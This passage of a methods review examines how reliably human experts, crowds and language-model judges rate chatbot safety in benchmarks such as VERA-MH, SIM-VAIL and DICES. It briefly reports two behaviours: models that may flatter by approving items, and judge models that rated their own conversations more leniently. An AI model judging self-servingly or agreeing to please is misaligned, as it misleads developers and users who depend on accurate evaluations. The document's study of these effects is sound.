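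The control items were also fairly easy. *Are LLMs better expert judges?* limits its conclusion to content that is conceptually distant from the construct and recommends using models alongside human experts for now. Control items are still a fairer test than using experts' ratings as the baseline, as *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) did with personality-test items. Under that design, a model scores lower when it notices something the experts missed.

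Song and colleagues gave ChatGPT the fifth seat on their panel but tried to limit the other four experts' use of AI tools. Partly for that reason, they showed the items by screen-sharing during live interviews instead of sending them in advance. The interviewers recorded the ratings as the experts gave them, which may have encouraged politeness, since it is harder to call an item unnecessary when its author is listening. Giving ChatGPT one vote is at least more realistic than counting ten calls to a model as ten votes, but it would be better still to report a model's ratings separately from the human ones.

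Benchmarks of AI behaviour raise a concern that personality tests do not. A model that tends to flatter users may also tend to approve the items a developer shows it. The developer of a flattery benchmark would then be relying on the fault the benchmark is meant to detect. Control items about politeness or encouragement would help to identify a model that was merely agreeing.

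## Studies of agreement among human raters

Two teams had mental health clinicians rate chatbots' replies to simulated users in distress and found very different levels of agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that three psychiatrists agreed only slightly better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.147, and concluded that experts hold incompatible views of good care. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found an alpha of 0.77 among six clinicians and concluded that experts can supply a reliable standard for judging chatbots.

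### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages in which invented users described problems such as hallucinations, suicidal thoughts or heavy drinking, some bluntly and some in hints. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to all 90. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored every reply, without knowing which model had written it, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors: severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability.

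The intraclass correlation for a single rater, ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. With all factors pooled it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the things rated. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled correlation to 0.525, which is only "fair" on Cicchetti's scale.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations, where their scores were on average 0.602 points from their mean, and to users with suicidal thoughts (0.598). They disagreed least about replies to users with ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox because clinicians have clearer safety rules for suicide than for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.024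 to 0.256). Each average is based on 36 replies.

### How alpha fell below zero

Alpha was −0.203 for the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a chatbot states its limits and whether it recommends professional help when needed. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in how severely the psychiatrists score can produce a negative alpha on its own.

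Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. Alpha's baseline comes from the pooled scores, half of them 4s and half 2s, so two scores drawn at random would match about half the time. The raters never match, so alpha is close to −1, even though neither rater scored any reply above another.

For three raters and a large set of replies, the version of alpha that uses squared distances works out at

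alpha = (R − S/3) / (R + E + 2S/3)

where R is the variance between replies, S the variance in the raters' severity and E the remainder, as in the formulas for the ICC. Alpha is negative whenever R is less than a third of S. ICC(2,1) has R alone on top, so it stays positive as long as the replies differ at all. On boundaries, the psychiatrists' mean scores were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, which makes S about 0.82. To keep alpha above zero, R would have had to exceed 0.27, and the ICC of 0.087 implies that it was far smaller.

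Rater C had the lowest mean and gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%). Jafari and colleagues note that when Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 96% of the time (163 of 170). That is hardly more than C's overall rate, and C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other replies (169 of 190). The ICC is tiny but reliably above zero, so the psychiatrists tended slightly to prefer the same replies and differed mainly in how strictly they rated them.

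In interviews afterwards, Rater C said that a high score required the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions clinically defensible and doubt that more training would reconcile them. They also object to averaging the scores, because the average represents no rater's judgement. The rubric supports this objection. A 4 and a 2 average to 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", from a chatbot that is still slightly too directive, and that description may not fit the reply both psychiatrists had read.

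The rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement. It requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role for a 4 and describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. Rater C seems to have scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the absence of overstepping. If the rubric had separate items for disclaimers and overstepping, the psychiatrists might have agreed on whether a reply had each, even if they disagreed about whether a chatbot should give a disclaimer.

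Jafari and colleagues also misread their own harm scale, on which a 5 means no foreseeable harm, when they describe Rater C. They portray C as consistently demanding, finding the replies both less therapeutic and more harmful than the other raters did, and cite C's mean harm scores of 4.73 and 4.78. Those scores make C the most lenient of the three on harm; Rater B was the strictest. A psychiatrist could coherently think that nearly every reply was harmless and that nearly every reply lacked a necessary disclaimer, but the paper doesn't describe C's view that way.

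### Six clinicians and VERA-MH

Spring Health, a mental health company in New York, developed VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test that ImpactBench drew on, and published the code. For the validation study, language models played ten users in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, drawn from a pool of six, rated each conversation independently.

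The clinicians filled in a form with 30 criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it referred the user to a 24-hour crisis service. Their answers determined a verdict on each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, conversing supportively and respecting the limits of AI. The possible verdicts were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". The most serious fault on a dimension decided its verdict.

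Of the 450 sets of three verdicts, 336 (74.7%) were unanimous, 113 split two to one and one split three ways. Pairs of clinicians therefore agreed about 83% of the time. Given how often they used each verdict, they would have agreed about 28% of the time by chance. Together, these rates are consistent with the published alpha of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

The form could have inflated this figure because it automatically marks the other four dimensions "not relevant" when a clinician finds no sign of risk on the first. Three clinicians who agree that a user is not at risk therefore add five agreements to the total by making one judgement each. Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha without these automatic verdicts, and also with the remaining verdicts treated as ordered, and got values between 0.76 and 0.81. A stricter check using the published counts, which assumes that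 every "not relevant" verdict was unanimous and excludes them all, still gives an alpha of about 0.71.

The disagreements that remained were often extreme. In the most common kind, 63 of the 229 disagreeing pairs, one verdict was "best practice" and the other was "high potential for harm". This can easily happen under the rubric, because a clinician who sees one serious fault must give the worst verdict, while a colleague who sees no fault gives the best. Clinicians disagreed most about guidance to human care, where 34% of verdicts were not unanimous. That dimension has many requirements, including crisis services, professional help, support from a trusted person and attention to whatever might stop the user from seeking help.

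Bentley and colleagues then gave the same form to four language models. The verdicts of GPT-4o, their main automated judge, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority verdicts, and the other three judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority of three is steadier than any one of its members, so the result for GPT-4o doesn't mean that it was more reliable than a clinician. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

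The judges did less well on dangerous behaviour. They missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 cases in which a majority of the clinicians found high potential for harm. As a judge, GPT-4o's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o to 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's conversations, and the other judges showed a similar pattern, so some of the variation is probably because some chatbots' replies are harder to rate.

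*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier judge with 15 clinicians who used a previous rubric. The judge was far too lenient. It gave "best practice" in 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% for the clinicians. It never rated the chatbot "actively damaging", while the clinicians did so 7% of the time.

All six raters in the 2026 study worked for Spring Health. Bentley and colleagues disclose that all ten authors were employees who held equity in the company, and they acknowledge that a shared workplace may have inflated the agreement. The ratings and conversations are public, so outsiders can check the calculations, but they can't tell from these data whether clinicians elsewhere would give the same ratings.

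The simulated users were less convincing than the labels. On average, the clinicians found the users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic, and their ratings of how openly a user disclosed risk matched the intended level just 36.5% of the time. A benchmark meant to include hints of risk may therefore contain fewer than its developers think, which matters because hints are harder for a chatbot to detect than plain statements. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with 100 user profiles, but the reliability figures come from the earlier version, which had ten.

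### Explaining the difference between the two studies

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 psychiatrists, chosen for their different backgrounds | 6 clinicians from one company |
| Ratings of each item | 3 | 3 |
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations |
| Form | 8 factors, each scored 1 to 5 | 30 criteria leading to 5 verdicts |
| Preparation | one 90-minute session | training, calibration and feedback after each batch of 30 |
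| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

Both teams calculated Krippendorff's alpha, so the choice of coefficient can't explain a gap this large. Bentley and colleagues' alpha also barely changed when they treated the verdicts as ordered.

Merging the five-point scale into fewer categories would have made little difference to agreement on boundaries. Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. If a 3 had counted as a pass, A would have passed all 360 replies and C would have failed at least 332 of them. Merging might help more on the other factors, where the psychiatrists differed less, and anyone can test this because Jafari and colleagues have released the ratings.

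The rated material probably accounts for part of the difference. The psychiatrists' mean scores on the two harm factors lay between 3.9 and 4.8, so most replies seemed fairly safe to all of them and differed little in score. Such uniformity lowers alpha even if raters make no more mistakes, but it can't account for Rater C's 332 identical scores. The VERA-MH verdicts were much more varied, with 31% "best practice", 34% "suboptimal" and 24% "high potential for harm".

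Concrete criteria better explain those results. VERA-MH has a written rule on the question that divided Raters A and C. The rule labels a chatbot "suboptimal" if it fails to disclose that it is an AI. Clinicians who use the form only have to check whether the chatbot disclosed this, so they can agree on the label even if half of them consider the rule pointless.

In VERA-MH's 2025 trial, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating only 43% of the time. Chance alone would have produced matches in roughly 40 to 44% of pairs, based on the shares of each rating that Belli and colleagues published. In the later study, pairwise agreement rose to 83%. Belli and colleagues credit the new form, which breaks the rubric into narrow questions, most of them answerable with yes or no. However, the team had also added training and calibration, and it used different conversations. This rough comparison is good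 evidence that clinicians' agreement can improve greatly, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

Feedback between batches can be ruled out as the main cause of the high agreement. Alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30 conversations, before the clinicians had received any feedback, and it fell to 0.77 over the later batches. The initial training and the shared employer are harder to rule out. Spring Health's clinicians may have learned the same procedures for handling risk well before they saw the form, while Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations. Having both groups rate the same conversations with both forms could separate the effect of the form from that of the raters, but neither study did this.

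### Ratings from crowds

Three raters are too few to show whether an unusual standard belongs to one person or to many people like them, and most labelling projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection large enough to investigate this. In one part of it, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters across age and ethnic groups. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy.

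Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, some because they had finished suspiciously quickly and others because they had given every conversation the same label. This left 104 raters and 36,400 sets of answers. Rater C, who gave 92% of replies the same boundaries score, would nearly have met the second criterion for removal. Only the interview showed that C was applying a rule, and Aroyo and colleagues report no interviews with the raters they removed.

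In a Rasch model, a simpler relative of the one that Kreitchmann and colleagues fitted to expert panels, the odds of an "unsafe" label depend on both the conversation and the severity of the rater. A Rasch analysis of the remaining raters' 36,400 ratings found that Asian raters detected safety problems 39.1% of the time, White raters 28.7%, and the other groups combined 33.9%. Everyone rated the same conversations, so the conversations can't explain the difference. The unsafe rate would be about a third higher in a benchmark that used only Asian raters than in one that used only White raters. Differences by age and gender were small and not statistically significant.

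This result is less certain than the number of ratings suggests, because it depends on 21 Asian and 25 White raters, and the analysts decided to merge the other groups after exploring the data. Asian and White raters differed by 1.05 on the model's log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.47 (p = 0.025). With so few raters, that standard error implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 among individuals within a group. Two people from the same group would therefore typically differ in severity by more than the two group averages did. A team that recruited one rater from each group would learn more about those individuals than about the groups.

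Which group of raters agreed most internally depends on the measure of agreement. Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among Latine raters when they used a reliability coefficient, but among White raters when they used the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The second measure does not correct for chance, so White raters may have ranked highest on it because they used the "unsafe" label less often.

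Groups of raters may also use the same scale differently. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) proposes ways to measure how raters of different ages, genders and ethnicities express the severity of a violation on an ordered scale. If one group reserves the top score for threats to life and another uses it for any serious insult, the same score can reflect different levels of concern.

Labels and scores don't show what a rater was thinking about. To find out, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, studied 5,372 comments from people who rated AI-generated images for harm. The 637 raters each judged about 50 images, shown with their prompts. Many assessed something other than what the form asked about. Some judged the prompt, remarking that it was racist although the image was harmless. Others treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, or marked down an image because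 it didn't match its prompt. The comments are an uneven sample, since a third of the raters left none and 14% left more than 20 each.

The raters also scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, on scales from 0 to 4. Every group gave higher scores for harm to others. Black raters' mean score was 0.39 higher than White raters' for harm to themselves (1.09 compared with 0.70), but only 0.19 higher for harm to others (1.23 compared with 1.04). If a form asks only "Is this harmful?", some raters will answer for themselves and some for other people, so the form itself will cause much of their disagreement.

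### Whether disagreement is error

Researchers draw conflicting conclusions from results like these. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, treat consistent severity and centrality (keeping to the middle of a scale) as errors that distort ratings. They use Rasch models to separate the quality of a response from the rater's behaviour. On this view, a response has a true score even when raters disagree, and its reference label should be the best estimate of that score. Developers should therefore train their raters well and correct statistically for any remaining differences.

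Aroyo and colleagues avoid calling rater differences bias, because they think these differences may matter to how well a model serves its users. Jafari and colleagues go further and argue that on a factor such as boundaries there is no true score to estimate, so a single reference label amounts to an unstated policy choice. They want experts to state their clinical outlook before rating, and developers to keep ratings from different outlooks separate. They also suggest that strong disagreement should trigger more cautious chatbot behaviour or human review.

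A statistical model could estimate that Rater C scores boundaries about 1.7 points lower than Rater A and adjust for the difference. This does little harm if a benchmark only ranks chatbots and the same psychiatrists score all of them. It matters more for a pass rate, because the adjusted rate would depend on which psychiatrists happened to be on the panel. If a pass required a 4, A's published figures imply that about 232 of the 360 replies (64%) would pass, while at most 28 (8%) would pass by C's scores. Estimating the gap between A and C also doesn't establish whether chatbots ought to give disclaimers.

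A weakness of the opposing view is that any careless rating can pass for a principled one. Jafari and colleagues rely on interviews held after the rating, when the psychiatrists may have found reasons for scores they had given on impulse. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once. Asking them to rate some replies again a few weeks later would have shown how often they contradicted themselves. A rater who gives the same score twice and can state the rule behind it has a different standard, while one who changes the score without a reason has made an error at least once. By removing 19 raters, Aroyo and colleagues accepted in practice that some ratings are simply bad.

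Jafari and colleagues have the better case against averaging on boundaries, but they go too far in concluding that the conflict can't be resolved. Whether a missing disclaimer counts as a failure depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A team can ask a content-validity panel to decide this before labelling starts, write the answer into the rubric and publish the objections. Spring Health did something similar when it invited public comments on VERA-MH for 60 days. If the rubric requires a disclaimer, a rater who overlooks a missing one has made a mistake, and training and statistical correction are reasonable responses. If the panel can't settle the question, the team can publish two pass rates, one with the requirement and one without.

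A written rule changes what the reference label means. In VERA-MH, a "best practice" verdict means that a conversation met Spring Health's criteria, not necessarily that clinicians in general would consider it safe. Clinicians can also still disagree when they use a written rule, as they did in 114 of the 450 sets of verdicts. For each of these, Bentley and colleagues used the majority verdict as the reference label, except in the single three-way split, where they used the psychologist's. If a benchmark published the split beside each label, readers could see whether a chatbot had failed on points where the clinicians were unanimous or on points they disputed.

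## Studies comparing automated judges with human raters

Clinicians could label the 90 conversations in the VERA-MH study, but labelling all 48,540 in ImpactBench by hand was impractical. Developers of large benchmarks therefore use an automated judge for most of the labelling, and they publish its agreement with human raters to show that its labels can replace human ones.

### The usual design

The standard procedure is for developers to have several people label each response in a sample, then combine their labels into a reference label, usually by majority vote. The judge labels the same responses, and the developers calculate how well its labels match the reference labels. If they are satisfied with the match, the judge labels all the other responses unsupervised. In AIR 2024, an early example, the kappa between the judge and human raters was 0.86, which is "almost perfect" on Landis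 and Koch's scale.

A figure like that supports the published scores only if the sample resembles the remaining responses, the reference labels are sound, and the judge errs at similar rates on every model and category. The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose people find 20 of 100 responses unsafe. One judge misses five of these and wrongly flags five others, so the unsafe rate is still 20%. Another judge misses ten and wrongly flags none, so the rate falls to 10%. Both judges agree with people on 90 responses, and their kappas are fairly close (0.69 and 0.62), but the second judge halves the unsafe rate. If that judge missed half of one model's unsafe responses and none of another's, two equally unsafe models would appear to differ by a factor of two.

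Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Developers should therefore publish the automated judge's rate beside the human raters' rate for each model, as well as the level of agreement between the judge and the raters.

### A judge's agreement with itself

Papers use "reliability" for several comparisons. Agreement between an automated judge and human raters is evidence that the judge's labels can replace human ones. Agreement between two automated judges shows how much the results depend on which model does the judging, although both models may misread the rubric in the same way. Agreement between repeated runs of one judge shows how much its labels vary by chance.

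Repeated runs can give different results because language models normally choose their words partly at random (sampling). Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each with identical prompts and settings. The models marked summaries of articles as factually consistent or inconsistent in one task, and in another, MT-Bench, they compared two chatbots' conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie.

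| Judge | Alpha across runs, summaries | Alpha across runs, MT-Bench | Accuracy of one run, summaries | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The accuracy columns give balanced accuracy against human labels, where guessing scores 50%. Qwen3, the most consistent model, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On average, two of its runs therefore agreed at most 74% of the time.

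Developers can make a judge give identical ratings on every run by switching sampling off. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this hurts accuracy, but accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in a single sampled run, no more than the typical variation between runs. Losing the benefit of voting is a clearer loss, since the majority vote of three sampled runs was 1.4 to 3 points more accurate than a run without sampling. Self-agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because switching sampling off made it perfect but left accuracy almost unchanged.

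These models are fairly small by current standards, but ImpactBench's much newer judge was also inconsistent, reaching only 0.731 across its three runs. It is unclear whether people are more consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks almost never have the same person label the same response twice.

### What the SIM-VAIL coefficients measure

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports all these kinds of agreement for one benchmark, SIM-VAIL. A language model played 30 users, each with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed. Each user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 conversations in all. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored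 single exchanges, both from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

| Comparison | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 810 conversations | r = 0.91 |
| Opus 4.5 with three wordings of the rubric | whole conversations | ICC(2,1) = 0.96 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and individual doctors | 488 ratings of 375 exchanges | r = 0.49 |
| Pairs of doctors | 104 exchanges | r = 0.41, ICC(2,1) = 0.31 |
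| Opus 4.5 and one psychiatrist | 270 conversations | ICC(3,1) = 0.73 |

The correlation of 0.91 between Opus's and GPT-5.2's overall risk scores, each a weighted combination of 13 scores, means that replacing Opus with GPT-5.2 would hardly change which conversations looked most worrying. One judge could still have scored every conversation higher than the other, since a correlation doesn't measure that difference. It also doesn't show that a clinician would rank the conversations the same way.

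The correlation of 0.49 is between the judge's ratings and those of clinicians. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors in Britain and the United States through an online platform and checked their medical licences. Only ten stated a specialty: six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. The other 17 may include psychiatrists. The doctors worked from a short instruction sheet with examples, while the judge had a rubric of about 5,000 words.

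The researchers chose exchanges evenly from all ten of the judge's score levels so that the doctors would see both dangerous and harmless replies. If the judge's scores are less evenly spread in the full set, the correlation there will be lower than 0.49. The researchers also subtracted each doctor's average score before calculating the correlations. This removes differences in how harshly the doctors scored, so 0.49 describes how similarly the judge and a doctor ordered the exchanges.

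Weilnhammer and colleagues emphasise that the judge agreed with a doctor more than two doctors agreed with each other. However, the difference is small (correlations of 0.49 and 0.41), and the doctors' figure comes from only 104 exchanges. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.56, which includes the judge's 0.49.

The psychiatrist whose ratings produced the 0.73 was Veith Weilnhammer, the first author, who also helped design the evaluation, write the simulated users and select the risk dimensions. Agreement with a designer is useful evidence that the judge applies the rubric as intended, but it isn't an independent check on the rubric. The paper describes the result as strong "absolute agreement", but ICC(3,1), as usually defined, measures only consistency. The 0.73 is also hard to compare with the 0.49, because the psychiatrist read whole conversations while the doctors read isolated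 exchanges.

SIM-VAIL also provides evidence that judges err more on some models than on others. Four of the audited chatbots (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each scored 357 conversations, including some of their own. On average, a model rated its own conversations 0.9 points less concerning than the other three did. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no general leniency towards models from the same developer as the judge.

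The paper states that no model judged itself in the main analyses. This is true of the scores for whole conversations, but Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine chatbots tested, also judged single exchanges and played the users. Sonnet had the lowest (best) conversation score, 1.02, which rose to 1.9 in a second audit with GPT-5 as user and judge. The next-best chatbot scored 3.02 in the original audit, so Sonnet probably still ranks first, although a strict comparison would put all nine chatbots through the second audit.

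### Why a judge can seem better than people

An automated judge often agrees with the raters' majority label more than the raters agree with one another, as the judge in VERA-MH did. This can happen even if the judge is less accurate than every rater.

An automated judge can agree with the majority of human raters more often than the raters agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose three raters each label 80% of responses correctly, there are two possible labels, and all mistakes are independent, including the judge's. Any two raters will agree on 68% of responses. The majority label will be right about 90% of the time, because the other two raters usually outvote one who makes a mistake. A judge that is right 80% of the time will match the majority on 74% of responses, and a judge that is right 75% of the time will match it on 70%.

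Comparing each rater with a majority that includes the rater's own vote creates the opposite problem, making an equally skilled judge look worse. In this example, a rater would match that majority 84% of the time. Something similar may have happened on MT-Bench, where people matched the majority human verdict 82.7% of the time and Qwen3 matched it 71.9% of the time. Some examples had only two human ratings, so a person's own vote could weigh heavily in the majority.

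SIM-VAIL compared its judge with individual doctors, which avoids the majority effect, but noise in the doctors' ratings still limits the correlation. If each doctor's score is a shared clinical view plus independent noise, and two doctors correlate at 0.41, then each correlates with the shared view at √0.41, or 0.64. Even a perfect judge of that view would correlate at only 0.64 with a single doctor. Under the same assumption, Sonnet's correlation of 0.49 with individual doctors implies a correlation with the shared view of 0.49 / 0.64, or 0.77. That is higher than one doctor's 0.64, about the same as the average of two doctors (0.76) and lower than the average of three (0.82).

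So Sonnet was arguably at least as useful as one of these doctors. But by the same calculation, Sonnet would be worse than a single doctor if the doctors' true correlation were at the top of its confidence interval, and almost perfect if it were at the bottom.

An automated judge that scores higher than one rater on this measure still cannot replace a panel, because adding doctors cancels out their individual quirks, while repeated runs of one judge share the same errors in applying the rubric.

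### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

A fairer comparison holds one rater back and asks whether that person or the judge better matches the others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test, the alt-test:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, typically 50 to 100 items. The judge labels it too.
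2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. They count the items on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and those on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share of items exceeds the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of automated labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts.
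5. They repeat this for every person and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

A judge can "win" the test while performing worse than the expert it is compared with. Suppose the judge does at least as well as the expert on 75% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The 15-point gap is within the margin allowed for experts, so the judge would win if the sample were large enough. The margin is widest for experts because their time costs the most. That makes sense on a tight budget but is hard to defend for suicide-risk labels. A safety team would do better to set the margin by the harm a wrong label could do.

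Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But a judge that passes overall can still fail in the category that matters most. In one dataset, four experts rated the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people, and GPT-4o won against three of the four. When the researchers separated the ratings into ten aspects of support, every model failed on four of them, often aspects that called for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

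Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their comparison always gives the majority label. This is appropriate if the goal is to imitate the group of human raters. If the raters share a blind spot, the test will favour a judge that has it.

The alt-test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced projects. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items with three human labels each, calculate Krippendorff's alpha, replace one human label per item with the judge's, and calculate alpha again. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − the human alpha) in at least 95% of the draws. If the human alpha is 0.60, the fall must be less than 0.04.

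With their default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The total rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best prompt, though this is somewhat generous because it gives a judge up to five attempts. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on hate speech, persuasion or loneliness. Close agreement among people evidently doesn't guarantee that a language model can reproduce their labels. People labelling the loneliness data had an alpha of 0.90, which fell to 0.61 with the best judge and 0.18 with the worst.

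One of the datasets was DICES, Aroyo and colleagues' collection of provocative conversations. Alpha among the human raters was only 0.20. Adding a judge's labels lowered it for 10 of the 11 judges and raised it to 0.22 for the other, Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model.

Omar and colleagues checked the test using photographs of objects whose correct labels are known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where right answers exist, but safety labels often lack them.

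The permitted loss grows as people disagree more, so the test becomes too easy when they hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for an alpha of at least 0.2. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study, at 0.77, would qualify easily, but Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists, at 0.147, would not. A team with agreement that low needs to fix its rubric before it validates a judge.

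Omar and colleagues also simulated a large and a small group of raters with different standards. Judges that followed the large group usually passed, even though they did not reflect the small group's standards. If a benchmark is meant to represent both groups, they suggest running the test within each one, which requires at least three labels per item from each group.

### When more than one label is defensible

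All these methods ask each rater for a single label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this forced choice can make a good judge look bad. They explain the problem in detail in an earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

In the invented benchmark's ambiguous reply, the chatbot calls the user's false claim "a fair point" but adds that astronauts report otherwise. Suppose 40% of raters think only "holds" is a reasonable label, and 60% think either label is. If those 60% must choose, and a third of them choose "gives in", the result is 20% "gives in" and 80% "holds". The reference label is then "holds", although most raters consider "gives in" a fair description. The same split would appear if 20% of raters were sure that the chatbot gave in and 80% were sure that it didn't,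 so the two situations can't be distinguished from forced choices alone.

The draft expresses this as

O = F E θ

where θ is the share of raters who, after careful thought, would endorse each set of labels ("holds" only, "gives in" only, or both). E describes careless errors, F describes how people choose when they consider several labels reasonable, and O is the distribution of single labels that the developers see. A judge may have its own habit when both labels seem reasonable, such as always choosing the more serious one. It will then disagree with the reference labels even if it interprets every response as people do.

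Guerdan and colleagues instead have raters select every label they consider reasonable. For each response, the developers calculate the share of raters who included "gives in". They also ask the judge the same question several times and calculate the share of its answers that include "gives in". They then choose a threshold that suits the benchmark's purpose, such as counting a response as a failure if at least half the raters consider "gives in" reasonable. They check how often the judge and the raters fall on the same side of the threshold, and whether they produce the same overall failure rate. With a threshold of one half, the ambiguous reply would count as a failure, so a judge that marked it "gives in" would be right. The usual method would count this as an error.

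Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. In the worst case, the usual method selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one their method selected. They measured performance on the assumption that developers should care about every label raters find reasonable. A team whose rubric settles ambiguous cases in advance, as VERA-MH's does for disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, has less to gain from their method.

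The model also assumes that all raters make careless errors at the same rate and resolve their doubts in the same way. Raters who differ in severity as much as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study may well break the second assumption. Teams can avoid estimating F by collecting sets of labels from the start. If there are only two labels, an even simpler solution is to add "maybe" and tell both the raters and the judge to use it whenever either label would be reasonable.

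## Surveys of what published benchmarks report

The panels and rating studies described so far are unusual because their authors published enough detail for readers to check them. Four literature surveys give a better idea of normal practice. Bean and colleagues reviewed language model benchmarks in general, and Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks. Klie and colleagues and, more recently, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how natural language processing (NLP) researchers describe their annotators, the people who label or rate text.

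| Survey | Sample | Who coded the papers | Counts expert panels | Counts rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 445 language-model benchmarks | 29 experts, usually one per paper | no | no |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | one author, checked by another | no | only mixed with other uncertainty |
| Klie and colleagues | 591 papers introducing text datasets | the researchers | no | yes |
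| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers | a language model | no | yes |

### Evidence of validity in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and NLP. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522, and the 29 experts kept 445. The sample therefore omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Only about 36 of the 445 (8.1%) concerned alignment, the category closest to the behaviour benchmarks discussed here.

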